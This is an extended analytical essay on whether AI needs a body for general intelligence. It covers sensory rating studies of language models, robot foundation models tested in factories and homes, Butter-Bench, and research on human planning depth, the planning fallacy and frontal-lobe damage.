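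The standard is also easier to meet than it sounds, because one person's ratings include mistakes and personal quirks. A model that gives roughly the average person's answer can therefore agree with each individual better than another individual would. GPT-4 did this for touch and for the hands and arms, but that doesn't show that it knows more about touch than people do.

In a second analysis, Xu and colleagues looked at how words relate to one another. "Pasta" and "roses" both get high ratings for smell, for example, but pasta is closer to noodles when sight and taste are included. The GPT models agreed with people almost as well on sensory features as on non-sensory ones, but much less on motor features. The Google models agreed with people much less on both sensory and motor features than on non-sensory ones, with no significant difference between sensory and motor. Neither family showed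 a steady decline from non-sensory to sensory to motor features, though both did worst, or tied for worst, on motor features.

Xu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the trouble with movement. People may rarely describe their movements in writing, or a learner may have to make a movement to know what it involves. The first would be a gap in the data, which more text or video might fill. Only the second would support the claim that a body is necessary for learning, and the ratings can't show which reason is correct.

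Xu and colleagues also tested whether training on images helps. If it does, GPT-4 should improve on GPT-3.5 most for the features most closely related to vision. It did, and how closely a feature relates to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, compared with 26% for Gemini's gains over PaLM. But GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. DeepSeek-V3, a later model that learned from text, did about as well as GPT-4 when they tested it, which is hard to explain if images were the main cause of GPT-4's gains.

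*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) more closely compared models that had learned from images with the corresponding text-only models. On a task about the sensory properties of words, the models with image training did no better and sometimes did worse. BERT, a text-only model, scored highest, at 72%. These studies don't establish that learning from images improves what a model knows about words, though it may help in other ways.

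Xu and colleagues collected their GPT ratings in mid-2023, so their results describe models now several generations old. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger GPT models rated the sensory side of words more as people do. GPT-4 came closest, but its ratings still differed from people's more than people's ratings differed from one another's. The gap seems to shrink as models improve, so treating the 2023 figures as a limit would be unwise.

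### From describing to doing

A more basic weakness of all these ratings is that they ask about human experience, which a model can describe by drawing on what people have written. A model could correctly rate how much people experience a flower through smell without being able to recognise a rose by its smell. A low score also doesn't mean that a model would fail at a practical task, since such tasks rarely require knowing how far "justice" involves the torso.

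Problems with right and wrong answers are more informative. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) used the Farnsworth D-15, a standard colour vision test in which a person arranges 15 coloured caps by hue. People with normal colour vision put them in a smooth circle. Colour-blind people confuse certain hues, and the pattern of their mistakes shows which type of colour blindness they have. Every frontier model in the study ordered the caps as a person with normal colour vision does.

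The researchers then told each model that it had one of three types of colour blindness, and which kind of light-sensitive cell was missing. The models gave part of the textbook account of that type. In another version, the researchers didn't mention colour blindness but altered the colours to look as they would to a colour-blind person. In this version, the models made the right kind of mistake in 54 to 59 of 60 trials.

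The models had presumably read a lot about colour blindness, but a description was no substitute for the altered colours. A person with normal vision who had read the same material would probably also find it hard to sort the caps as a colour-blind person does, so this failing may not be peculiar to machines. Still, the study shows how easily testers can mistake knowing what people say about an experience for being able to do what that experience makes possible.

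Bread dough raises the same problem for touch. A model can explain that dough is ready when a dent made with a finger springs back slowly, because many cookbooks describe this test. To find out whether the model can use this fact, a researcher could press a sensor into several unfamiliar doughs, give the model the readings, and ask which doughs are ready. Experienced bakers should judge the same doughs twice, once from the readings and once by hand. If the bakers also fail with the readings, the sensor has missed something that fingers pick up. If they succeed and the model fails, the model lacks a skill that they have, which a written exam about baking would not reveal.

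A model may also have seen the answer to a written physical problem during training. Test designers can reduce this risk by inventing objects, as researchers did when they asked blind adults about colour. If a model can work out how to lift an invented object that is hot and slippery, it is doing more than repeating advice it has read.

The right model to test also depends on the claim. We can learn very little from BERT's rough knowledge of colour about current models, which learn from images and often from video. For the same reason, the success of current models can't show that text is enough. Researchers need a strong model trained on text alone to test Bender and Koller's prediction fairly, but they should test the most capable models, whatever their training data, to find out whether AI lacks general intelligence today.

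### Comparing a four-year-old with a chatbot

Yann LeCun thinks the trouble with text is partly that there is too little of it. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. His argument rests on a simple calculation. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and visual information reaches the brain at about 2 megabytes per second:

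$$16{,}000\ \text{hours}\times 3{,}600\ \text{seconds}\times 2\ \text{MB}\approx 115\ \text{TB}$$

A large language model might learn from 20 trillion tokens, the small pieces into which software divides text, at about 3 bytes each:

$$20\ \text{trillion tokens}\times 3\ \text{bytes}=60\ \text{TB}$$

So the child has received nearly twice as much data through the eyes alone. The arithmetic is right, but a byte count measures how much space data takes up, not how much anyone can learn from it. A child who looks at a kitchen wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes, and almost every moment is like the one before. An encyclopedia of that size would contain about 20 million words. If the useful part of what the child sees would fit into a hundredth of the space, it comes to little more than 1 terabyte, far less than the text. Text contains repetition too, but people usually write down only what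 they think is worth saying.

A defender of LeCun can reply that repetition is useful. A learner can predict the next moment of a scene only because it resembles the last one, and making such predictions may teach it that objects persist and that unsupported things fall. This is a good point about video, but it has nothing to do with the 115 terabytes. One camera left running would record 16,000 hours in less than two years, so if the number of bytes were what mattered, developers could easily make up the difference.

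How a model learns also makes a large difference. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) used a different method to train a small language model, which matched vision models more closely than language models 660 times larger and trained on over 100 times as much text. Matching a vision model is a narrow measure of success, but the result shows that we can't tell what a system has learned from the size of its training data.

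Blind children are the clearest counterexample. A child born blind receives almost none of the 115 terabytes. Yet according to research reviewed in *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026), blind children learn grammar on the same timeline as sighted children and use words such as "look" and "see" appropriately from an early age. Some develop more slowly than others, and some have difficulty with things that only sight can teach. These effects are far smaller than we would expect if visual data were the main source of a child's understanding. But this is evidence only against the importance of sight, because blind children still hear, touch and move.

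Two parts of LeCun's argument still hold. Some information about the world, such as how hard to press on dough, rarely gets into text, and children learn from very little language. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read, yet a four-year-old who has read nothing can hold a conversation. Something other than the quantity of language must be helping the child, perhaps the senses, an evolved head start, or other people. This is a strong argument that current models learn inefficiently. It doesn't show that they can't learn the same things, because a developer can supply far more language than any child hears.

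LeCun's emphasis on watching may also be misplaced. Bender and Koller describe an experiment in which infants from English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. The infants who learned had someone who responded to them. This fits the studies in which children in wheelchairs remembered a room better when they had chosen the route. It also suggests that training a model on more recorded video may not give it everything a child gets from four years in the world.

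## Testing general-purpose models in robot bodies

A model that can explain how to fold a towel may still be unable to fold one. Running the model in a robot is a good way to find out, because researchers can check whether the towel ends up folded. They can also change what the robot learns from while keeping its body the same, which they can't do with a child.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Like Brooks, he appealed to evolution, arguing that perception and movement are so old that we do them without noticing the effort, whereas abstract thought is recent and still feels hard.

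Roboticists still run into this problem. In 2025, Kanishka Rao of Google DeepMind said that things people find intuitive are quite hard for robots, according to Inc. Russia. For systems that learn from data, another possible explanation is that people have written a great deal about mathematics but hardly anything about how tightly to hold an egg. If missing data is the main reason, robots should improve quickly once developers collect enough recordings of people and robots handling objects.

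A recent challenge gives some support to this view. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed 15 everyday tasks for robots, such as opening a door with a round knob and hanging up a buttoned shirt. He expected them to take years, but Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that the robotics company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. The robots were unreliable, averaging a 52% success rate by the company's own count. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data, in addition to the robot data the company had already used for training.

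That earlier training was essential. The company also trained a standard vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, to do the same tasks without that training. This model failed at all of them, including spreading peanut butter, though it had presumably learned a lot about peanut butter from text and pictures. On average it got 9% of the way through the tasks, compared with 72% for the company's own model.

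### From an instruction to a movement

Google DeepMind built its first Gemini Robotics model by adding physical actions as a new kind of output to Gemini 2.0, which already handled text and images. This is a typical way to make a vision-language-action model. Such a model converts the camera images, the instruction and usually the current positions of the robot's joints into lists of numbers. From these it computes the next short stretch of movement, such as where each joint should be over the next fraction of a second. The motors carry out the movement, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

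Developers train such a network mostly on demonstrations, often recorded while a person steers the robot. They adjust the network until the movements it produces closely match those in the demonstrations.

Large networks tend to contain more knowledge, but they also take longer to compute each movement, and a robot must react quickly if a cup is slipping out of its hand. Many developers therefore split the work between a slow part that interprets the scene and a fast part that controls the body. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, split its February 2025 Helix model this way. According to VIPS's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, the slow part has about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and updates seven to nine times per second. It sends a summary of what to do, as a list of numbers, to the fast part, which has 80 million parameters and issues 200 commands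 per second.

If someone asks the robot to put a cup in the sink, the slow part identifies the cup and locates the sink, while the fast part tightens the fingers if the cup slips. A later version added a third layer for balance. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* states that this layer replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code with a learned network. This is consistent with Dreyfus's view that nobody could fully write down bodily skill as rules.

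### Sorting parts in a car factory

Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, is based on the expectation that a general model's knowledge of the world will help it control a robot. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, one part of the system analyses instructions and camera video to plan what to do, and another generates the movements.

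DeepMind tested the system on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory, including serving food with tongs and tying a bow on a gift box. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that the system's success rate was 30% to 100% higher than earlier versions', depending on the task. These are relative gains, so a 100% gain could mean going from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%.

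The system also controlled Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them in trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96% of the time in what DeepMind calls a pilot, but nobody outside the company has checked the figure.

The robots' training went beyond text and images, so this success doesn't show that a model can learn such work from those alone. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes several weeks of further training before the robots went to the factory. DeepMind also used real demonstrations, thousands of simulated attempts, and 5,000 hours of touch data from handling objects, which ordinary video doesn't provide.

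### Doing chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure took a different approach with Helix 2.5, which it announced in September 2026. In *Introducing Index*, Figure argues that the data needed for a general-purpose robot isn't on the internet and has to come from the real world. It pays people to film themselves working at home or in places such as restaurants and factories, and they had uploaded more than 16 million videos by the time of that announcement. To build the dataset, which it calls Index, Figure filters out poor and near-identical clips, then adds written captions.

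Figure built Helix 02 on an existing vision-language model but trained Helix 2.5 on Index from random starting values, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). It then trained the model further on three chores and tested it in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. None of the training data came from these homes, and the data for the three chores didn't include the toys, towels or bedding used in the tests.

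Figure set the scoring rules in advance. An attempt succeeded only if the robot finished the whole chore without a person having to step in for safety. For comparison, Figure tested an identical network that had learned the same chores without first training on Index. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026) gives the results for each chore.

| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
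|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13–15 toys in a basket, with one minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded with their corners within an inch of each other and put in a basket, with three minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed and the duvet smooth, with one minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
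| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text rounds the overall figure without Index to 9%, although 35 out of 420 is 8.3%.

The robot might have done somewhat better or worse in another 420 attempts. If every attempt were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be

$$0.564\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.564\times0.436}{420}}\approx0.564\pm0.047$$

or roughly 52% to 61%. But attempts in the same home aren't independent, because they share the same rooms and furniture. A very low bed or a slippery table could spoil several attempts in a row. Suppose Figure made 14 attempts in each home, and their results had a correlation of 0.2. The margin of error would then be $\sqrt{1+13\times0.2}\approx1.9$ times as large, giving an interval of about 47% to 65%. Even this interval would apply only to similar homes, and rented homes in one part of California aren't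 typical of homes everywhere.

The gap between the two versions is much too large for this uncertainty to explain. If Figure's numbers are right, training on Index clearly helped, though Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the numbers haven't been independently peer-reviewed. However, the test only compares earlier training on Index with no earlier training. To find out which company chose the better approach, someone would have to train one version of the same robot on Index and another on general text and images, then teach both the same chores.

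The test was also narrow, because Figure used a separate version of the model for each of the three chores. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure doesn't claim to have solved general humanoid robotics.

### Why the two success rates measure different things

The 96% and 56% results come from different kinds of tests, so they don't show that DeepMind's robots are far more reliable than Figure's. DeepMind's factory robots repeated one job with a known set of parts, and the company could keep improving their training for that job. Figure's household robots had to work with furniture and objects they had never encountered. UA.News reports that Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at DeepMind, said developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do a broad range of tasks. The 96% is evidence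 of accuracy in a specific situation, while the 56% is evidence of how well a few learned chores carry over to new places.

The way each company counts successes also makes a big difference. Suppose a robot has a 96% chance of putting away each toy, and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of putting away all 14 is

$$0.96^{14}\approx0.56$$

So a robot that is 96% reliable with individual toys would fail to tidy the room almost half the time. By the same calculation, Figure's 40% success rate at tidying corresponds to about 94% per toy. Infobae doesn't specify whether DeepMind's 96% is for single brackets or full trays. If it is for single brackets, a tray of ten would be entirely correct only about 66% of the time.

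Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, avoids this confusion in its review of robots by separately assessing reliability, speed relative to a person, and transfer to new environments and objects. In a demonstration described by 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), Helix 2.5 took more than five minutes to fold four towels, which was well within Figure's time limit but longer than most people would take.

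### Language models directing a robot

Both companies trained their systems extensively on movement, so neither test shows how well an ordinary language model could direct a robot. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking language models to help when someone says "pass the butter". It divided the job into five tasks that involved finding things, getting around a building and dealing with people. The robot was a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled machine, so the models didn't have to control any fingers. DIGITIMES lists GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the six models tested.

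In *LLM robots can't pass butter*, the best models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The people sat at a computer and steered the robot the same way the models did, using the same wheels and camera, so the hardware can't account for most of the gap. This is nearly the comparison we would need for the robot that fails to cook dinner in a strange kitchen.

The models had the most trouble with planning movements through space over several steps and with understanding what people wanted. Sharrock and colleagues had expected them to do badly because models had done poorly on their earlier test, Blueprint-Bench, in which models had to produce floor plans from photographs of flats. That test involved no robot, which suggests that the trouble with space doesn't come only from having to control a machine.

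The people in Butter-Bench had spent their lives moving around buildings, which may be why they did so well. But children with spinal muscular atrophy learned about space without moving around on their own. The models tested are also about a year old, and newer ones might do much better.

### The ten-year-old and the teenager

LeCun often notes that a ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher the first time someone asks, and that a 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He points out that AI systems can pass the bar exam, but no robot can yet do chores like the child, and no car can learn to drive as quickly as the teenager.

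The comparison with the teenager leaves out most of her learning. By 17, she has been awake for more than 80,000 hours, during which she has learned to judge distances, follow moving objects and guess what other people are about to do. She has probably also watched other people drive for years. The 20 hours cover only what is new about driving, so it would be fairer to compare them with the extra training a robot needs after it has learned a lot about movement.

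Even so, LeCun is right that people learn such things from much less data than machines do. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, but their developers needed millions of miles of driving data. Needing so much data counts heavily against the machines under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, but much less if general intelligence only requires being able to do the task.

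The child with the dishwasher is harder for AI to match because she can do the job in a kitchen she has never seen. Figure's Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher without human help in a four-minute demonstration, but it relied on data from the places where it would work. Helix 2.5 works in new homes, but Figure tested it on only three chores. To match the child, a robot would have to do a chore it hadn't trained on, in a house it hadn't seen, after someone explained the chore once.

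### What a failed task shows

When a robot drops a plate, the cause may be bad hardware, slow responses or missing data rather than a failure to understand plates. Researchers can test for each of the first three.

Having a person steer the same robot, as in Butter-Bench, tests whether the hardware can do the task. In Butter-Bench, the hardware didn't cause the models' failures. But on a task that needs fine finger control, such as buttoning a shirt, the hardware might make even a skilled operator fail.

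Slow responses are a particular risk for Gemini Robotics 2.5, because it runs on cloud servers and its commands take time to reach the robot. The delay matters more with a falling cup than with a towel lying still. To measure its effect, researchers could give a human operator the same delay, or test the robot on a version of the task in which nothing moves while it computes. If the robot fails only when things keep moving, a faster computer might be enough to fix the problem.

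If a system improves when developers change only its training data, its earlier failures were probably caused by missing data. Training on Index raised Helix 2.5's success rate from 8% to 56% without any change to the robot or the network's design, so the version without Index failed mostly because it lacked relevant experience. Physical Intelligence tested an earlier model in more detail, measuring how often the robot went for the right object when the instruction named something unfamiliar. The full model did so 94% of the time. The rate fell to 80% when the model was trained without general web data, such as captioned images, and to 33% when it was trained without data from robots in many other homes.

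Poor understanding becomes a more likely cause of failure once researchers have ruled out hardware and speed, especially if the model also fails when it doesn't have to move anything. They could check this by asking the model to direct a skilled helper, as in the kitchen test, and seeing whether its instructions make sense. Scoring the choice of object separately from finishing the job, as Physical Intelligence does, also helps. A robot that picks up a cup when asked for a plate has misunderstood something, but one that drops the right plate may just have a poor grip.

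Missing data can cause poor understanding. Physical Intelligence's robot went for the wrong objects because it failed to connect words with things, and more varied data largely fixed the problem. So a failure of understanding doesn't show that this kind of system could never learn to understand.

### What a successful task shows

Figure's results count against the claim that a system can learn physical skills only through its own body. Most of Helix 2.5's success depended on videos of people, whose bodies differ from the robot's. But the model also needed extra data on each chore. If Figure collected this data by steering its robots, some of the learning came from the robot's own body.

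Figure had reported a purer example a year earlier in *Project Go-Big*, in which robots could navigate cluttered rooms after training only on video filmed from a person's point of view. Navigation requires much less precise contact than folding a towel, so this result may not extend to skills that depend on touch.

Physical Intelligence trained a model on videos of people by treating them as data from another kind of robot, with the 3D positions of the person's hands as its actions. In one experiment, the robot data covered putting eggs in cartons, but only the human videos showed how to sort them by colour. The researchers found that the robot could use what the model learned from such videos once the model had trained on sufficiently varied robot data. Experience from robot bodies may therefore make recordings of people more useful, even if it isn't always necessary.

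Google DeepMind's work also suggests that physical skill isn't tied to one body. *Gemini Robotics 2*, which describes the previous version of the system, claims that developers can adapt it to any two-armed robot in a few hours. A person who lost her arms and received mechanical ones would probably need much longer to learn to use them well.

None of these systems learned physical skills without data about bodily action. Index shows people using their hands, and the internet video that Meta's V-JEPA 2 mainly learned from shows people and objects moving. Physical Intelligence came closest to testing a model without such data, but its standard vision-language model had some training on the tasks before it failed all of them. For physical skill, the evidence supports the weaker claim that the training data has to include *somebody's* bodily experience.

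It is much less clear that the rest of general intelligence depends on physical skill. Language models can do advanced mathematics without being able to make a bed, and Helix 2.5 can make one even though it did not start from a model trained on internet data. To test whether bodily experience improves other abilities, researchers could give two copies of a model the same large amount of extra training, one on robot data and the other on something else. They could then compare the copies on problems that involve no physical objects, such as finding a mistake in a contract or scheduling a week of meetings. If the copy trained on robot data did better, that would be evidence that bodily experience helps with more than physical tasks.

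## Measuring human planning for a fair comparison

The other difference between people and AI systems is that people can pursue a goal for years. Yet when researchers measure how far ahead people look before they act, they usually find only a handful of steps. It would therefore be unfair to fault a machine for not looking years ahead. A fair test has to start from what people do, including how they manage with such short plans.

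### Why looking far ahead is costly

With $b$ options at every step, a planner that looks $d$ steps ahead has $b^d$ sequences to compare. With ten options and six steps, that is

$$10^6=1{,}000{,}000$$

A person who spent one second on each sequence would need eleven and a half days, and a seventh step would raise that to almost four months. In chess, each player has about thirty moves to choose from, so looking three moves ahead for both sides means comparing $30^6$, or 729 million, sequences. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) points out that planning a route or a meal has the same problem.

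A planner can avoid most of this work by ignoring unpromising options. If it keeps only the three most promising of the ten options at each step, $3^6=729$ sequences remain, though the best sequence may not be among them. It can also divide the problem. If it chooses a point to reach after three steps, it can plan the two halves separately, which leaves $10^3+10^3=2{,}000$ sequences instead of a million. This only works if that point lies on a good route. People use both shortcuts, so the number of steps they look ahead is a poor guide to how hard a problem they can solve.

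### How many moves people look ahead

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) measured how deeply people plan in a larger version of noughts and crosses. The team chose this game because chess is so complex that researchers struggle to predict an individual player's moves, while many laboratory tasks end too soon for anyone to plan deeply. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions.

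Nobody can observe a plan directly, so the researchers inferred it from people's moves. They wrote a program that imitates a human player:

- It gives each position a quick score by counting useful patterns, such as several pieces of one colour in line.
- It tries out moves and the opponent's replies, and keeps extending whichever line of play currently scores best for both sides.
- It drops moves that score badly, and sometimes overlooks a pattern, as a distracted person would.

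They then adjusted the program's settings for each person until its choices matched that person's as closely as possible. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play the adjusted program has found when it stops searching.

In games between 40 people, the adjusted programs predicted 41% of the moves held back for testing, which is good for a board with up to 36 empty squares. They also predicted, less precisely, how long people would think and which squares they would look at. Checking thinking time and gaze matters because a program could choose the same moves as a person without searching the same way.

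By this measure, people looked four to six moves ahead, counting the opponent's moves, which is only two or three turns each. Another 30 people played five sessions against computer opponents, and their depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move by the end. They also overlooked fewer patterns. Their Elo rating, a score based on game results, rose by 90 points. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Depth also grew with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app who played in their own time.

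The increase in planning depth with practice is better established than the estimated depth. Players' own accounts and some earlier studies suggest that people look less far ahead than the estimate. The program plans its later moves only loosely and often keeps searching after its choice is settled. When the researchers let it stop sooner, the estimated depth fell, but the effect of practice remained. The estimate also comes from people who had played for some time. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses a search of about five moves to represent an expert with hours of experience, and proposes a simpler kind of thinking for people who have just learned the rules.

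In another experiment, van Opheusden and colleagues gave people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, people planned further ahead but played no better, perhaps because they also overlooked more patterns on the board.

People plan to different depths in other tasks. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes gem-collecting puzzles that require looking one to eight steps ahead. At each level of difficulty, a simulated planner with exactly the required depth best matched most of the participants' first plans. *The Planning Horizon for Movement Sequences* found that people prepare about three or four physical movements in advance and put most of the effort into the next one. There is no single human planning depth to use as a standard for machines, and a definition of general intelligence that required searching dozens of steps ahead would probably exclude people.

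### When people stop looking

Huys and colleagues studied how people decide which possible futures to ignore when planning. In their experiment, 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, and every move gained or lost a fixed amount. The volunteers had to choose a sequence of two to eight moves that earned as much as possible, so the longest problems had $2^8=256$ possible sequences.

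Some moves brought a large loss but made a gain of 140 possible afterwards. The loss was 140 for one group, 100 for another and 70 for a third. People tended to stop thinking about a sequence when they reached the large loss, so they never considered the gain that followed. This did not hurt the first group's results, because another sequence was always just as good. The group with the loss of 70 did much worse by stopping there, but stopped just as readily.

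People treated a loss as about 1.4 times as important as an equal gain, but the tendency to stop remained after Huys and colleagues allowed for this, so a simple dislike of losses doesn't explain it. They estimated that 40 of the 46 people were more likely to stop after a large loss than elsewhere. A cook who thinks this way would reject a menu as soon as she pictured an hour of making stock, without considering the three quick dishes that the stock makes possible.

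In other situations, people are better at judging how much thought to give a decision. Researchers can observe this by hiding the gains and losses on a map of possible routes. People can click on a place to reveal what it holds, but each click takes three seconds. They mostly explore the route that looks best so far, and they tend to stop once it is clearly ahead of the next best. If the biggest gains and losses lie at the ends of the routes, they look there first. On average, their earnings came within one point of the most anyone could expect to earn with the same number of clicks. However, planning in your head differs from clicking on a map in that you also have to remember what you have already considered.

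*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* applies the same idea to chess, where researchers believe that experts examine far fewer positions than AI systems do. A short search may therefore be a sensible use of limited effort. Testers should consider this possibility for machines too, because an AI system that looks only two steps ahead may be unable to look further, or the task may not reward it for doing so.

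### Pursuing a goal for years

Someone who wants to become a doctor sets herself a subgoal, such as passing the entrance exam, and plans in detail only for that, instead of searching through every sequence of actions between now and her first patient. According to *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, people choose subgoals that reduce the computation planning requires, and a large experiment supported this account.

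A good subgoal can be off the most direct route. *A space of goals* gives the example of "aiming off", which mountaineers use in fog. A walker looking for a bridge over a stream heads for a point well to the left of it. When she reaches the stream, she knows she has to turn right. If she had aimed straight for the bridge and missed, she wouldn't know which way to turn.

Subgoals also let people revise their plans. The student doesn't have to know at 17 which branch of medicine she will enter, because she can decide after she has seen a few. Until then, much of her progress can come from habits such as studying every evening after dinner. Habits can also mislead people. In the experiment with the boxes, one move often led to the large gain, and people still made that move about 40% of the time when they would have no moves left to collect the gain.

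People need a reason to act now on a distant goal. The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis call the ability to relive past events and imagine future ones "mental time travel." A student who can picture herself in the exam hall in June has a reason to study in February, when nothing around her rewards it. But she could imagine the exam vividly and still have no idea how to prepare, so mental time travel isn't enough for planning.

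People also get a great deal of help from tools and institutions. A student uses a calendar to keep track of her exams, and takes notes so she doesn't have to remember every lecture. The university divides her degree into courses and terms, so she never has to plan it as a whole, and it sets deadlines. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) describes a classroom survey in which students said they finished 73% of their projects on the day of the deadline. Without deadlines, the same students might look much less persistent.

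### How badly people estimate time

The planning fallacy is people's confident belief that their own project will go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler and colleagues tested it on 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their final-year theses. They asked each student for a best estimate of the submission date, an estimate assuming everything went as well as possible, and an estimate assuming everything went as badly as possible.

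| Estimate | Average prediction | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, about 1.6 times their best estimate. This average understates how long they took, because it leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. But the students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

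When Buehler and colleagues asked people to think aloud, the participants mostly described how they would do the task and seldom mentioned how long earlier tasks had taken. In a further experiment, the bias disappeared when people had to connect their past experience with their prediction. So people had the information they needed but didn't use it unless prompted. *Backward planning* notes that researchers have found the same tendency in many personal, academic and work-related tasks.

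Working with others doesn't necessarily make estimates more accurate. In an experiment reported in The Psychologist, people made more optimistic estimates in a group, where they thought more about their own skill and their teammates' apparent ability. Institutions can be even less accurate. In 1957, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in early 1963 and cost $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million.

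These errors show poor forecasting more than an inability to finish, since the opera house did open. An agent that estimates a report will take two hours and delivers it in three has made a proportionally smaller error than the average student in the study. It would be unfair to conclude from this error that the agent can't plan.

### Planning after damage to the frontal lobes

If intelligence depends on planning, people who lose the ability to plan should also do worse on intelligence tests. Brain injuries provide a rough way to check this. *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) reports on three people with injuries that involved the front part of the frontal lobes. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence.

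The researchers then gave the patients two tests in which they had to organise several fairly simple tasks for themselves over 15 to 30 minutes. In one, they had to run errands in a London shopping street, such as buying a brown loaf and collecting the information they needed to send a postcard, while spending as little money as possible. In the other, they had to divide their time among six tasks. All three patients had severe difficulties with both tests and typically spent too long on a single task.

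Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients formed intentions but failed to bring them back to mind later unless something in front of them reminded them. A cook with this problem might plan a meal perfectly and decide to check the fish in ten minutes, but not think of it again until the smoke alarm went off. On this explanation, the patients had lost some of their persistence but may have been as good as ever at working out what to do.

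The neuroscientist John Duncan questions whether their intelligence was intact. *Binet's Error* explains that he distinguishes fluid intelligence, which people use to solve new problems, from crystallised intelligence, which includes vocabulary and other things they have learned. An intelligence test that relies heavily on crystallised intelligence could miss a loss of fluid intelligence. Duncan thinks the frontal lobes support fluid intelligence by setting goals, keeping them active and checking progress towards them.

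*Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, by Roca, Parr and colleagues, including Duncan, tested how far lower fluid intelligence could explain patients' difficulties. It entirely explained why the patients did worse on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to discover a rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. But it didn't fully explain their trouble with another group of tests, including one in which they had to divide limited time among several jobs in an imaginary hotel. That test closely resembles the ones Shallice and Burgess used, so Duncan's explanation is weakest for the kind of test that matters most here. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022), which Duncan also co-wrote, credits Shallice and Burgess with showing that lifelike tasks can reveal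 such problems.

Even the results for standard tests are in dispute. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports that, even after adjustment for fluid intelligence, patients with frontal damage did worse than healthy people on tests of producing words quickly and resisting distraction. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* cites a study that found no link between frontal damage and lower scores on a pattern-completion test, a common measure of fluid intelligence. It also describes later work that ties general intelligence to a network across the frontal and parietal lobes. Patients with frontal damage may therefore differ from one another because their injuries affect different parts of this network.

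Adjusting for fluid intelligence may also remove some of the planning ability that researchers want to study. If Duncan is right, solving a new problem on a test already requires people to set goals and keep track of them. His theory makes planning more central to intelligence, but the three patients suggest that people can lose much of their ability to organise tasks and still do well on tests.

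More precise measures of planning could help. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* used the four-in-a-row game with patients who had damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes. The program that imitates a player has separate settings for searching and for overlooking patterns, which can help researchers tell whether a patient looks less far ahead or misses more of what is on the board.

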